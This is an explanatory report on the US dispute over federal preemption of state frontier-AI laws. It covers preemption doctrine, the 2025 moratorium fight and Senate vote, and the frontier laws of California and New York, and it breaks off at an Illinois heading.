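# Federal versus State Authority over Frontier AI in the United States: Positions and Coalitions

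## What federal preemption is and which state AI laws are at stake

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It shapes the rules for most large American industries, including banking, air travel, prescription drugs and car safety. Since 2025 it has also been one of the main disputes in American AI policy, because the states have passed many AI laws and Congress few. By July 2025 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, had counted more than 149 key AI laws in at least 40 states since 2019, under governors of both parties. The White House and much of the industry call the result a "patchwork" and want one national rule instead. The dispute is sharpest over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, which laws usually define by the computing power used in training and the developer's revenue.

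As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides these state laws. The main attempts to override them in the past year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The general arguments for and against preemption are older than AI. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a legal primer for Congress, reports that supporters of broad preemption usually cite uniform national rules and the expertise of federal agencies, while opponents cite the value of policy experiments in the states and voters' closer control over state government. Opponents also argue that state courts compensate people whom regulators failed to protect.

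### The Supremacy Clause and the two kinds of preemption

Article VI of the Constitution makes federal laws "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow them, so a valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it. It can be hard to tell whether the two conflict, and the Supreme Court decides by looking at what Congress intended.

In express preemption, Congress includes a clause in a statute specifying which state laws it displaces. Small differences in wording can greatly change the clause's reach. The Airline Deregulation Act bars states from enacting laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline, and the Supreme Court read that phrase broadly enough to stop a state from policing fare advertisements. The railroad safety statute is narrower, displacing state rules only where a federal regulation is "covering" the same subject. Under that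 statute, the Court held that federal speed limits blocked a lawsuit over a train's speed, but it let a claim over inadequate warning devices at the crossing proceed. A ban on state "requirements" normally includes duties that courts enforce in injury lawsuits, but the Court read the boating statute's ban on "a law or regulation" as covering only what legislatures and agencies enact. In an AI statute, the choice between these terms could decide whether someone harmed by a model can still sue its developer under state law.

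Preemption is implied when no clause in the federal statute settles the question and a court infers the intent to preempt from the statute's structure and purpose. Sometimes federal regulation covers a field so completely that it displaces even state laws that agree with it, as with nuclear safety. More often the dispute is over whether state and federal law conflict. In the Supreme Court's stock example of impossibility, no seller could obey both a federal law forbidding the sale of avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state law forbidding the sale of any with less than 8 percent.

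Federal law also overrides state law that obstructs what Congress set out to achieve, but this test is much less predictable. In 2000 the Supreme Court barred a suit that faulted Honda for leaving out a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints. In 2011 it let a suit over a Mazda seatbelt proceed, even though the federal rule also offered a choice, because the Court did not think that choice was a significant aim of the rule. Judges sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' ordinary powers over health and safety, but Adkins and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently.

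There is little federal AI law so far from which courts could infer preemption. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, Bullock (2025) doubted that many of the state laws the White House dislikes would be vulnerable to implied preemption without significant new federal regulation. A federal AI statute would change that. Courts may find that a statute impliedly preempts state laws that its preemption clause doesn't cover, so even a narrowly drafted one could displace more state law than its sponsors intended.

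### Why an executive order cannot cancel a state law

Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to executive branch officials and does not bind state legislators. Bullock wrote that the order President Trump signed against state AI laws in December 2025 "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made the same point in a post on X quoted in LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*, and added that Congress could, in theory, preempt state laws through legislation.

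A president can still put pressure on the states, but each method needs legal authority from outside the order. The Justice Department can sue a state, but the order gives it no new right to do so, as the Brennan Center points out. Its lawyers must find a ground in the Constitution or existing federal law. One possible ground is the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that limits how far states may burden interstate trade even when Congress has not acted. Bullock thinks it is a weak ground here. In a 2023 case about pork, the Supreme Court generally confined the doctrine to laws that purposely favor in-state businesses, and the best-known state AI laws don't do that.

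A valid federal regulation can preempt state law just as a statute can, but an agency has only the powers that Congress gave it. Legal experts cited in Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) saw no authority for the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to override state AI laws as the order envisages. They also questioned the threat to withhold federal grants, because the Constitution leaves spending decisions to Congress. Bullock nonetheless expected that threat to influence state lawmakers more than anything else in the order. A state that fears losing money may drop a bill before any court rules.

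### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

Congress can preempt state law narrowly or broadly. A floor is a federal minimum that displaces weaker state rules but leaves stricter ones in force. A ceiling is a federal maximum, so states may not require more than federal law does. A moratorium bars states from enacting or enforcing rules for a set time, whether or not a federal rule replaces them.

Suppose Congress requires the developer of a frontier model to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, while State A allows 15 days and State B allows only 24 hours. If a developer that operates in both states discovers an incident at 9 a.m. on a Monday, State B's deadline is 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the federal deadline is 9 a.m. on Thursday, and State A's deadline is the Tuesday two weeks after State B's.

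If Congress wrote no preemption clause, both state rules would probably survive. A developer that reported on Tuesday morning would meet all three deadlines, so it is possible to obey them all. State B's rule would be preempted only if a court concluded that Congress deliberately gave developers the full 72 hours, much as the Court read the airbag rule.

Under a federal floor, State A's 15-day deadline is preempted and State B's 24-hour deadline remains in force. The developer reports to State B by Tuesday and meets the federal deadline on Thursday. These deadlines are easy to compare. The comparison would be harder if State B allowed 96 hours but required a much fuller report, because someone would have to decide which rule protects the public better. In the federal statutes on telephone billing and real estate settlement, Congress left that judgment to a federal agency.

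A federal ceiling overrides State B's 24-hour deadline, so the developer has until Thursday in every state. A pure ceiling leaves State A's rule in place because it requires less than federal law, but the rule has no practical effect because the developer must still meet the federal 72-hour deadline. Many existing statutes go further and bar any state requirement "in addition to, or different than" the federal one. That wording overrides State A's rule too, and a state could keep only a 72-hour rule of its own. The Supreme Court applied such a clause to California's slaughterhouse rules in 2012, even though slaughterhouses could have complied with both sets of rules. A state may still attach its own remedy, such as the right to sue for damages, to a rule that matches the federal one.

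Under a moratorium, neither state can enforce its deadline. If Congress enacts only the moratorium, the developer does not have to report to anyone while it lasts. If Congress also enacts the 72-hour duty, the practical result is the same as under a ceiling until the moratorium ends.

| What Congress enacts | State A (15 days) | State B (24 hours) | When the developer must report |
|---|---|---|---|
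| 72-hour duty, no preemption clause | Probably stands, without practical effect | Probably stands | Tuesday in State B, Thursday under federal law |
| 72-hour duty as a floor | Gives way | Stands | Tuesday in State B, Thursday under federal law |
| 72-hour duty as a ceiling | Stands, without practical effect | Gives way | Thursday |
| Moratorium with the 72-hour duty | No enforcement | No enforcement | Thursday |
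| Moratorium alone | No enforcement | No enforcement | Never, while the moratorium lasts |

The outcome for State B therefore depends on whether Congress chooses a floor or one of the alternatives. A floor would do little for a company that wants a single national deadline, because the company would still have to meet the strictest state's deadline.

A savings clause limits preemption by listing the state laws that a federal law leaves in force. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of 2026, would stop states from placing certain new duties on AI developers. According to Broadband Breakfast, its savings clauses preserve generally applicable law, protections for minors, rules for those who deploy or use AI, and the states' own purchasing rules. In the invented case, a savings clause for minors might preserve State B's 24-hour deadline where the incident involved a child. But a savings clause does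 not always prevent preemption. The car safety statute contained one, and the Court still found the airbag suit preempted.

A sunset is the date on which a legal provision expires unless Congress renews it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft with a three-year sunset. If the 72-hour ceiling expired after three years, State B could again demand reports within 24 hours, provided it had not repealed its law. Sunsets give both sides something to bargain with. Opponents of preemption can treat the loss as temporary, and supporters gain time to establish a federal rule that Congress may prefer to keep.

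### Development rules and deployment rules

Preemption proposals also differ in which state laws they would override, and they usually distinguish between rules on development and rules on deployment. A development rule applies to the company that builds a model, such as a requirement to publish a safety framework. A deployment rule applies to those who offer or use a model for a purpose such as hiring or companion chat. The draft bill described in GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), for instance, would preempt state laws on AI development.

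A practical reason for drawing the line there is that a developer typically trains one model and sells it across the country, so a single state's development rule can change the product for everyone. But an employer in Denver who uses software to screen applicants can follow Colorado's rules without affecting anyone in Ohio. Defenders of state authority can respond that if only the developer can make a model safe, states that lose power over development lose the power that matters most for severe risks.

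The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are development rules. They require developers of large advanced models to create protocols against catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack or a large-scale hack, and Illinois also requires an independent audit, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Laws on training-data disclosure are also development rules. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI, which produces text, images and other media, to post a summary of the data used to train their systems.

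Laws on chatbots and children are mostly deployment rules, and they have spread well beyond Democratic states. Between January and June 2026, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska passed such laws, as did Colorado, Connecticut and Oregon. Many require companies to tell people they are talking to a machine, or restrict what a chatbot may do with minors. Connecticut's law bars a companion chatbot from interacting with anyone under 18 unless its makers have programmed it not to encourage self-destructive behavior and have given parents tools to manage its use.

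Newer rules on automated decisions at work also regulate how AI is deployed. In May 2026 Colorado adopted a law, based largely on notice, for companies that deploy AI in important areas such as employment. It replaced a 2024 act that required both developers and deployers to guard against algorithmic discrimination. The Associated Press found that state lawmakers had commonly retreated from broad attempts to hold developers accountable for bias and returned with narrower bills.

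Rules on developing AI can be hard to separate from rules on deploying it. OpenAI, for example, is both a developer and a deployer because it builds models and runs ChatGPT. A state could write the same child safety requirement for chatbots as a duty to change how the company trains its model or how it offers the model to users. If a federal law preempted only development rules, which state rules survived would depend heavily on how broadly courts read the word "developer".

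### How a preemption clause gets through Congress

An ordinary bill needs a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 of 100 votes in the Senate. Senators can block most legislation by refusing to end debate, known as the filibuster, unless three-fifths of the chamber votes to end it. Neither party has had that many seats during the preemption fight. Republicans have held 53 since January 2025. Democrats will hold 56 from January 2027, according to *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (Greene, 2026). Any 41 senators can therefore block a preemption bill, whether they think it goes too far or does too little.

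Budget reconciliation is the main way around the Senate's 60-vote threshold. This fast procedure for changing federal spending and revenue limits debate and lets a bill pass by simple majority. However, the Byrd rule lets any senator object to material that does not belong in a budget bill. *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists six tests, two of which bear on AI. A provision fails if it does not change spending, revenue, or the terms on which the government spends or collects money. It also fails if its budgetary effects are "merely incidental" to its other purposes. The Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, reviews the text beforehand. If the presiding officer upholds an objection, the Senate removes the offending text and proceeds with the rest of the bill. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, the same threshold reconciliation is used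 to avoid.

A plain ban on state AI laws does badly under these tests because it is a regulatory policy with little effect on the budget. Its supporters can improve its chances by offering federal grants only to states that stop enforcing their AI rules. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) describes such a redraft, which uses broadband grants. The change weakens the measure, since a state can refuse the grant and keep its laws. Wealthy states such as California and New York could do this more easily than small rural states, which have fewer of the contested laws.

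The annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, attracts preemption clauses for a different reason. Congress had enacted a defense authorization for 64 fiscal years in a row through fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), and many policymakers see the bill as a way to pass other measures. The version for 2025 ran to 794 pages, and a member who dislikes one clause on AI may hesitate to vote against the whole bill. But the bill can be filibustered, so its managers have reason to leave out anything that could lose them votes.

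The president can veto any bill that passes both chambers, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each. As Mesa (2026) points out in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, President Trump keeps the veto until January 2029. If all 56 Democratic senators in the new Congress backed a federal floor, they would need four Republican senators to end debate on it and eleven to override a veto in the Senate.

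## The proposed moratorium on state AI laws and the Senate's 99–1 vote, 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill that President Trump called his "big, beautiful bill". Because the bill used budget reconciliation, it could pass the Senate without Democratic votes. The moratorium passed the House and went through three versions in the Senate before senators voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Republican leaders tried unsuccessfully to revive it in November through the annual defense bill.

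### How the House ban became a condition on broadband money

Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the clause on May 11. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (Tech Policy Press, 2025). The ban would have covered laws already in force, and the clause put no federal rules in their place.

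The moratorium also covered far more than frontier AI. The version that later came to the Senate floor defined an automated decision system as any process that uses machine learning, statistics or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation that influences or replaces a human decision. That definition would cover software that ranks job applicants or tenants.

The committee debated the text on May 13 and into the next morning. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that members rejected an amendment to remove the moratorium. They then approved the package 29 to 24 along party lines, according to the National Law Review. Before the bill reached the House floor, Republicans limited the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed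 moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican and then a close Trump ally, voted for it, though her vote alone could have defeated it. She wrote in June that she had not known the clause was there, according to Winsome Marketing.

The next obstacle was the Senate's Byrd rule on budget bills. Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025) had already reported that the clause might break Senate rules. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. His first version barred states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband fund. In late June he narrowed the condition to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

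Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, did not believe the condition was so limited. Her office said the new version still had a back door to the entire broadband fund, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. The final compromise text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), supports that concern. It let the responsible federal official cancel "grant funds awarded" to a state that had accepted any of the new money and then broke the conditions, and did not limit this to the new money. A state that accepted a small AI grant and kept enforcing its AI laws could have put its ordinary broadband grants at risk.

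| Version | Date in 2025 | Length | States it would bind | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House committee text | May 11 | 10 years | All | |
| Text the House passed | May 22 | 10 years | All | Covers only AI in interstate commerce; spares laws with criminal penalties |
| Cruz's first Senate text | Early June | 10 years | Those seeking money from the $42 billion broadband fund | Turns the ban into a funding condition |
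| Cruz's revised text | Late June | 10 years | Those taking money from a new $500 million fund | Shrinks the fund at stake |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise | June 29 | 5 years | Those taking money from the $500 million fund | Names child safety and artists' rights among the exempt laws, with a limit on the burden they place on AI |

### Who wanted the moratorium

Supporters mainly argued that AI is a national market. In a June 9 letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business associations cited more than 1,000 AI bills that state and local lawmakers had introduced that year. They argued that even states with no AI law would be affected, because companies would build one national product to satisfy the states that did regulate. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told Cruz at a May hearing that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. House Republicans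 added that so many sets of state rules would make it too difficult to develop effective federal ones, according to Government Technology's *House Republicans Push 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation*.

Cruz's office said the measure aimed to keep states from "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation", and supporters regularly warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China catch up. The White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed the measure. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta.

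The Chamber's point about spillovers is persuasive for rules on AI development, but the moratorium would also have blocked state rules on deployment. The figure of 1,000 bills also overstates the burden on companies, since most bills never become law.

Another objection was that Congress did not need to block state laws in advance. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* points out that the moratorium would have suspended laws already on the books. If Congress can do that, it can also wait until a particular state law causes trouble and override it then. Supporters could reply that companies would bear the costs in the meantime, and that Congress might take years to act. Texas, Cruz's own state, did not wait for Congress and enacted an AI law less than three weeks after his office had warned against state regulation.

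### Who opposed it

State officials of both parties organized against the moratorium within weeks. In early June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states wrote to Congress asking it to drop the measure. They included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers urge Congress to reject AI regulation moratorium*. The lead authors were Brandon Guffey, a Republican from South Carolina, and Liz Larson, a Democrat from South Dakota. The legislators wanted to keep their power to deal with deepfake scams, algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs, StateScoop reported. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who had worked at Google for five years, objected to the ban's ten-year length, which he called "a lifetime in technology".

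Forty state attorneys general, Republicans and Democrats, sent their own letter, which ended with an offer to work with Congress on AI. They had a direct stake because they enforce most of the laws the moratorium would have suspended. Colorado's Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, signed the joint letter and described his state's experience in a separate one, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*. On June 26, groups representing states, cities and counties also opposed the moratorium in a letter that NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, published.

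Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders on June 27, asking them to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, a former press secretary to Trump, led the effort. The Republican governors (2025) praised the bill and Trump's aim of American AI dominance, but objected that the moratorium would suspend state protections for ten years while everyone waited for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. They also complained that Congress was burying a major change in a budget bill without public debate. The signatories made up a majority of Republican governors, but did not include the governors of Texas or Florida.

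The governors cited popular laws: Arkansas's protection against unauthorized use of a person's likeness, its ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people, and Utah's requirement to tell people when they are interacting with AI. None of these deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models. California enacted the first frontier law only in September, after the Senate vote. Frontier laws thus escaped federal preemption in 2025 largely because people with other concerns were defending state rules about children, consumers and artists.

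Parents and child-safety groups also opposed the moratorium. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot maker over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that it would let AI companies sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability". Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, objected that states would lose their protections and get nothing from Washington in return. The consumer group Public Citizen counted faith leaders and more than 130 advocacy groups among the measure's opponents, and unions opposed it too.

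Greene became one of the loudest Republican opponents in Washington. After the vote she wrote that "federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now" (CalMatters, 2025). In the Senate, Josh Hawley of Missouri, a populist critic of large technology companies, and Rand Paul of Kentucky, a libertarian, joined Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee in writing to Majority Leader John Thune to oppose the moratorium. According to *Senate drops ai moratorium budget bill*, the signatories had different reasons, including that the clause would automatically curtail existing state laws.

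Democrats opposed the moratorium as a bloc. The California House Democrats (2025) wrote to Senate leaders on June 5 to object to its breadth, and Cantwell defended state rules on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. But she was also open to federal rules, and said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that removing the clause would let senators work together on a new federal framework.

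### The Blackburn–Cruz deal and its collapse

Blackburn mattered most because she opposed the moratorium but was willing to bargain. Her state, Tennessee, had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent, with support from Nashville's country music industry. On Sunday, June 29, she announced a deal with Cruz. The moratorium would last five years instead of ten, and the text would name several kinds of state law that could remain in force, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. In a statement quoted by PYMNTS, Blackburn said the change would protect what states like Tennessee had achieved.

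Lawyers and advocates soon found a problem in the wording. The exemption covered generally applicable laws "such as" those on the list, but only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The ELVIS Act might not have qualified, because it was written largely for AI and nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. A legal analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued from the placement of a comma that the burden test applied to every law on the list, and concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to save would probably not survive. Arnold and Bullock (2025), writing for LawAI on the night the text came out, reached the same view and predicted extensive litigation.

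Defenders read the clause more generously. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argued that the moratorium already spared broad bodies of law such as civil rights and consumer protection, and that the compromise simply named a few more examples. A court might have treated an ordinary fraud law that way, but this reading does little for a statute aimed specifically at AI, the kind Blackburn had set out to protect.

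Blackburn withdrew her support on Monday evening. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*, she said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She said Congress could not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed laws on children's online safety and privacy that override state law. She thus accepted preemption in principle, but only where Congress had put a federal protection in place.

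She then filed an amendment with Cantwell to remove the moratorium altogether. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) also lists Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the amendment's sponsors. Its operative text was "Strike section 40012."

The Senate reached the amendment after 4 a.m. on July 1, during a 27-hour session of votes on the budget bill. Cruz first called up the compromise. He said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" and claimed it would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. He blamed its failure on China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, noted that he did not mention the many Republican state officials who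 had opposed it.

Cruz then withdrew the compromise. He said many senators would prefer not to vote on the subject. He proposed adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of individual positions, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Cruz and 98 other senators voted to remove the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The Senate passed the rest of the bill later that day by 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on July 4, according to Inside Privacy.

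### What the 99–1 vote measures

The 99–1 vote does not prove near-unanimous opposition to the moratorium, though opponents of preemption have cited it as proof ever since. Most Republicans voted to remove the moratorium only after the deal had failed and its author had given up. Cruz was among the 99, even though he had spent weeks promoting it. Tillis's lone vote against removing it is not clear evidence of support either, because he opposed the budget bill as a whole and had just announced that he would not seek reelection.

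The positions senators took beforehand suggest a much closer contest than the final 99–1 vote. The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, counting independents who sit with them. Since the moratorium was already in the bill, opponents needed a majority to remove it. Even with every Democrat, they needed four Republicans, because three would produce a 50–50 tie and a tied amendment fails. Earlier in the same session, an amendment to remove a tax credit for private school scholarships failed this way when three Republicans joined all 47 Democrats in voting for it.

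On Monday night, after Blackburn had turned against the deal, the reporter Diego Areas Munhoz counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium. If he was right, opponents were one vote short. Cruz told him "the night is young". By the time of the vote, however, at least five Republicans (Blackburn, Hawley, Paul, Collins and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska) had signed the letter to Thune or sponsored the amendment to remove the clause. Together with the Democrats, they would have made 52 votes, enough to pass the amendment but far fewer than 99.

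It is harder to say whether the compromise would have passed with Blackburn's support. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that it had momentum until she left. Steyer, who opposed the moratorium, also said that hours before the vote it had looked as if it might survive. Cruz's claim that it would have passed "easily" is still probably too strong. If Hawley, Paul and Collins had all opposed the five-year text and no Democrat had supported it, the vote would have been tied 50–50 and Vance would have decided it. But the two senators who signed the letter to Thune had objected to an earlier version, and some of the three might have accepted the exemptions.

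The governors' letter also had a mixed effect. Of the 53 Republican senators, 32 represented states whose governors had signed it, including Thune. Yet if the Monday night count was accurate, nearly all of them were ready to vote for a moratorium three days later. The letter may have mattered more once the deal collapsed, when a vote to keep the clause would have put a senator on record against their own governor and gained nothing. Some Republicans also had substantive objections. Axios (2025) reported that they valued their own states' AI rules and disliked the risk to internet grants.

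Most likely, a narrow majority of senators opposed the moratorium without a deal, and the Senate was close to evenly split on the compromise. The vote also provides little evidence of senators' views on preemption in general, because they were voting on whether to suspend state rules without replacing them, and both sponsors of the winning amendment wanted federal legislation.

### The second attempt, through the defense bill

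The White House returned to the idea in July, when its AI Action Plan proposed withholding some broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws. On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said House leaders were trying to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they had not released the text of the ban.

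This time Trump publicly backed the effort. On November 18 he wrote that the country needed "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", and told Congress to put it in the defense bill or pass it separately. He cited competition with China, as the supporters of the first moratorium had, and added that states were trying to force "Woke AI" on developers. The next day a draft executive order against state AI laws became public, so members of Congress knew the White House was preparing to act without them.

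The summer's opponents regrouped within days, and Hawley, Greene and Sanders all spoke out. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties signed a new letter on November 25, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). They warned about scams, chatbots that feed delusions, and AI tools that engage children in inappropriate conversations, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Rep. Matsui, a California Democrat, objected to both the defense bill clause and the draft executive order in a November 26 letter (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025).

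Sponsors also needed more votes than in July, because the defense bill required 60 in the Senate. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii on the Commerce Committee, called the proposal "a poison pill", meaning an addition that could make the whole bill lose support. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, said the clause had nothing to do with defense and noted that neither Thune nor the House speaker, Mike Johnson, had pushed for it prominently. Trump's support could put pressure on Republicans, but it gave Democrats no reason to provide the remaining votes needed.

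Congress passed the defense bill in December without the moratorium, and Trump signed his executive order the same month.

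## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

While Congress argued over a moratorium, three large states passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. California's became law in September 2025, New York's in December 2025 and Illinois's in July 2026. A federal frontier statute with a preemption clause would displace these laws first. All three grew out of SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

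### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to regulate AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to keep the ability to shut such a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused such harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic, which had won amendments, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

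In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academic experts for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, emphasized transparency and reporting. A few weeks later, Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, with the same emphasis, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

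SB 53 kept the computing threshold that Newsom had criticized. It replaced the cost test with a revenue test, placing the heaviest duties on developers that take in more than $500 million a year, so it still singled out the biggest companies. Wiener gave up most of the state's power over them by dropping the shutdown requirement, the audit and the ban on releasing a dangerous model. Newsom signed SB 53 despite its focus on size, which makes it doubtful that this was his main objection in 2024.

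The law, whose full text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for and limits catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer writes its own framework but breaks the law if it does not follow it. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

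Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office. If people are in imminent danger, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report dangers and sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

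The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's (2025) analysis. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the final votes. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they signed the European Union's AI code or reached a safety agreement with a federal agency. Business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. The state Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The vote probably fell close to party lines, since Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats and both of the bill's legislative sponsors were Democrats.

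Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he presented the law as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework. New York and Illinois both used it as a blueprint.

### How Hochul rewrote New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had already passed its own frontier bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on June 12, 2025. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who was running for Congress by the time it became law, sponsored the bill. It was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It used SB 1047's tests of computing power and cost, barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

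Governor Kathy Hochul then delayed acting on the bill for six months. This gave her leverage, because the bill would have died if she had not acted by the end of the year, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains. She proposed replacing its text with the exact wording of California's weaker law. Legislators negotiated some stricter provisions back in, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

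Hochul signed the original bill in December, about a week after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. New York governors often negotiate such changes, which the legislature passes in a second bill called a chapter amendment. In her approval message, Hochul objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

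The amendments to New York's RAISE Act adopted California's definition of covered models, its framework and its reports on new models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). They also removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for the city's technology companies, welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

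The legislators did keep a much tighter deadline than California's, requiring developers to report safety incidents to New York within 72 hours. They also secured a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can write rules. Developers must also file disclosures with the state, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). The rulemaking power may be the most important of these gains because it lets New York add detail to its law without another vote in the legislature, whereas California's law leaves most such changes to lawmakers.

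### Illinois and the independent audit

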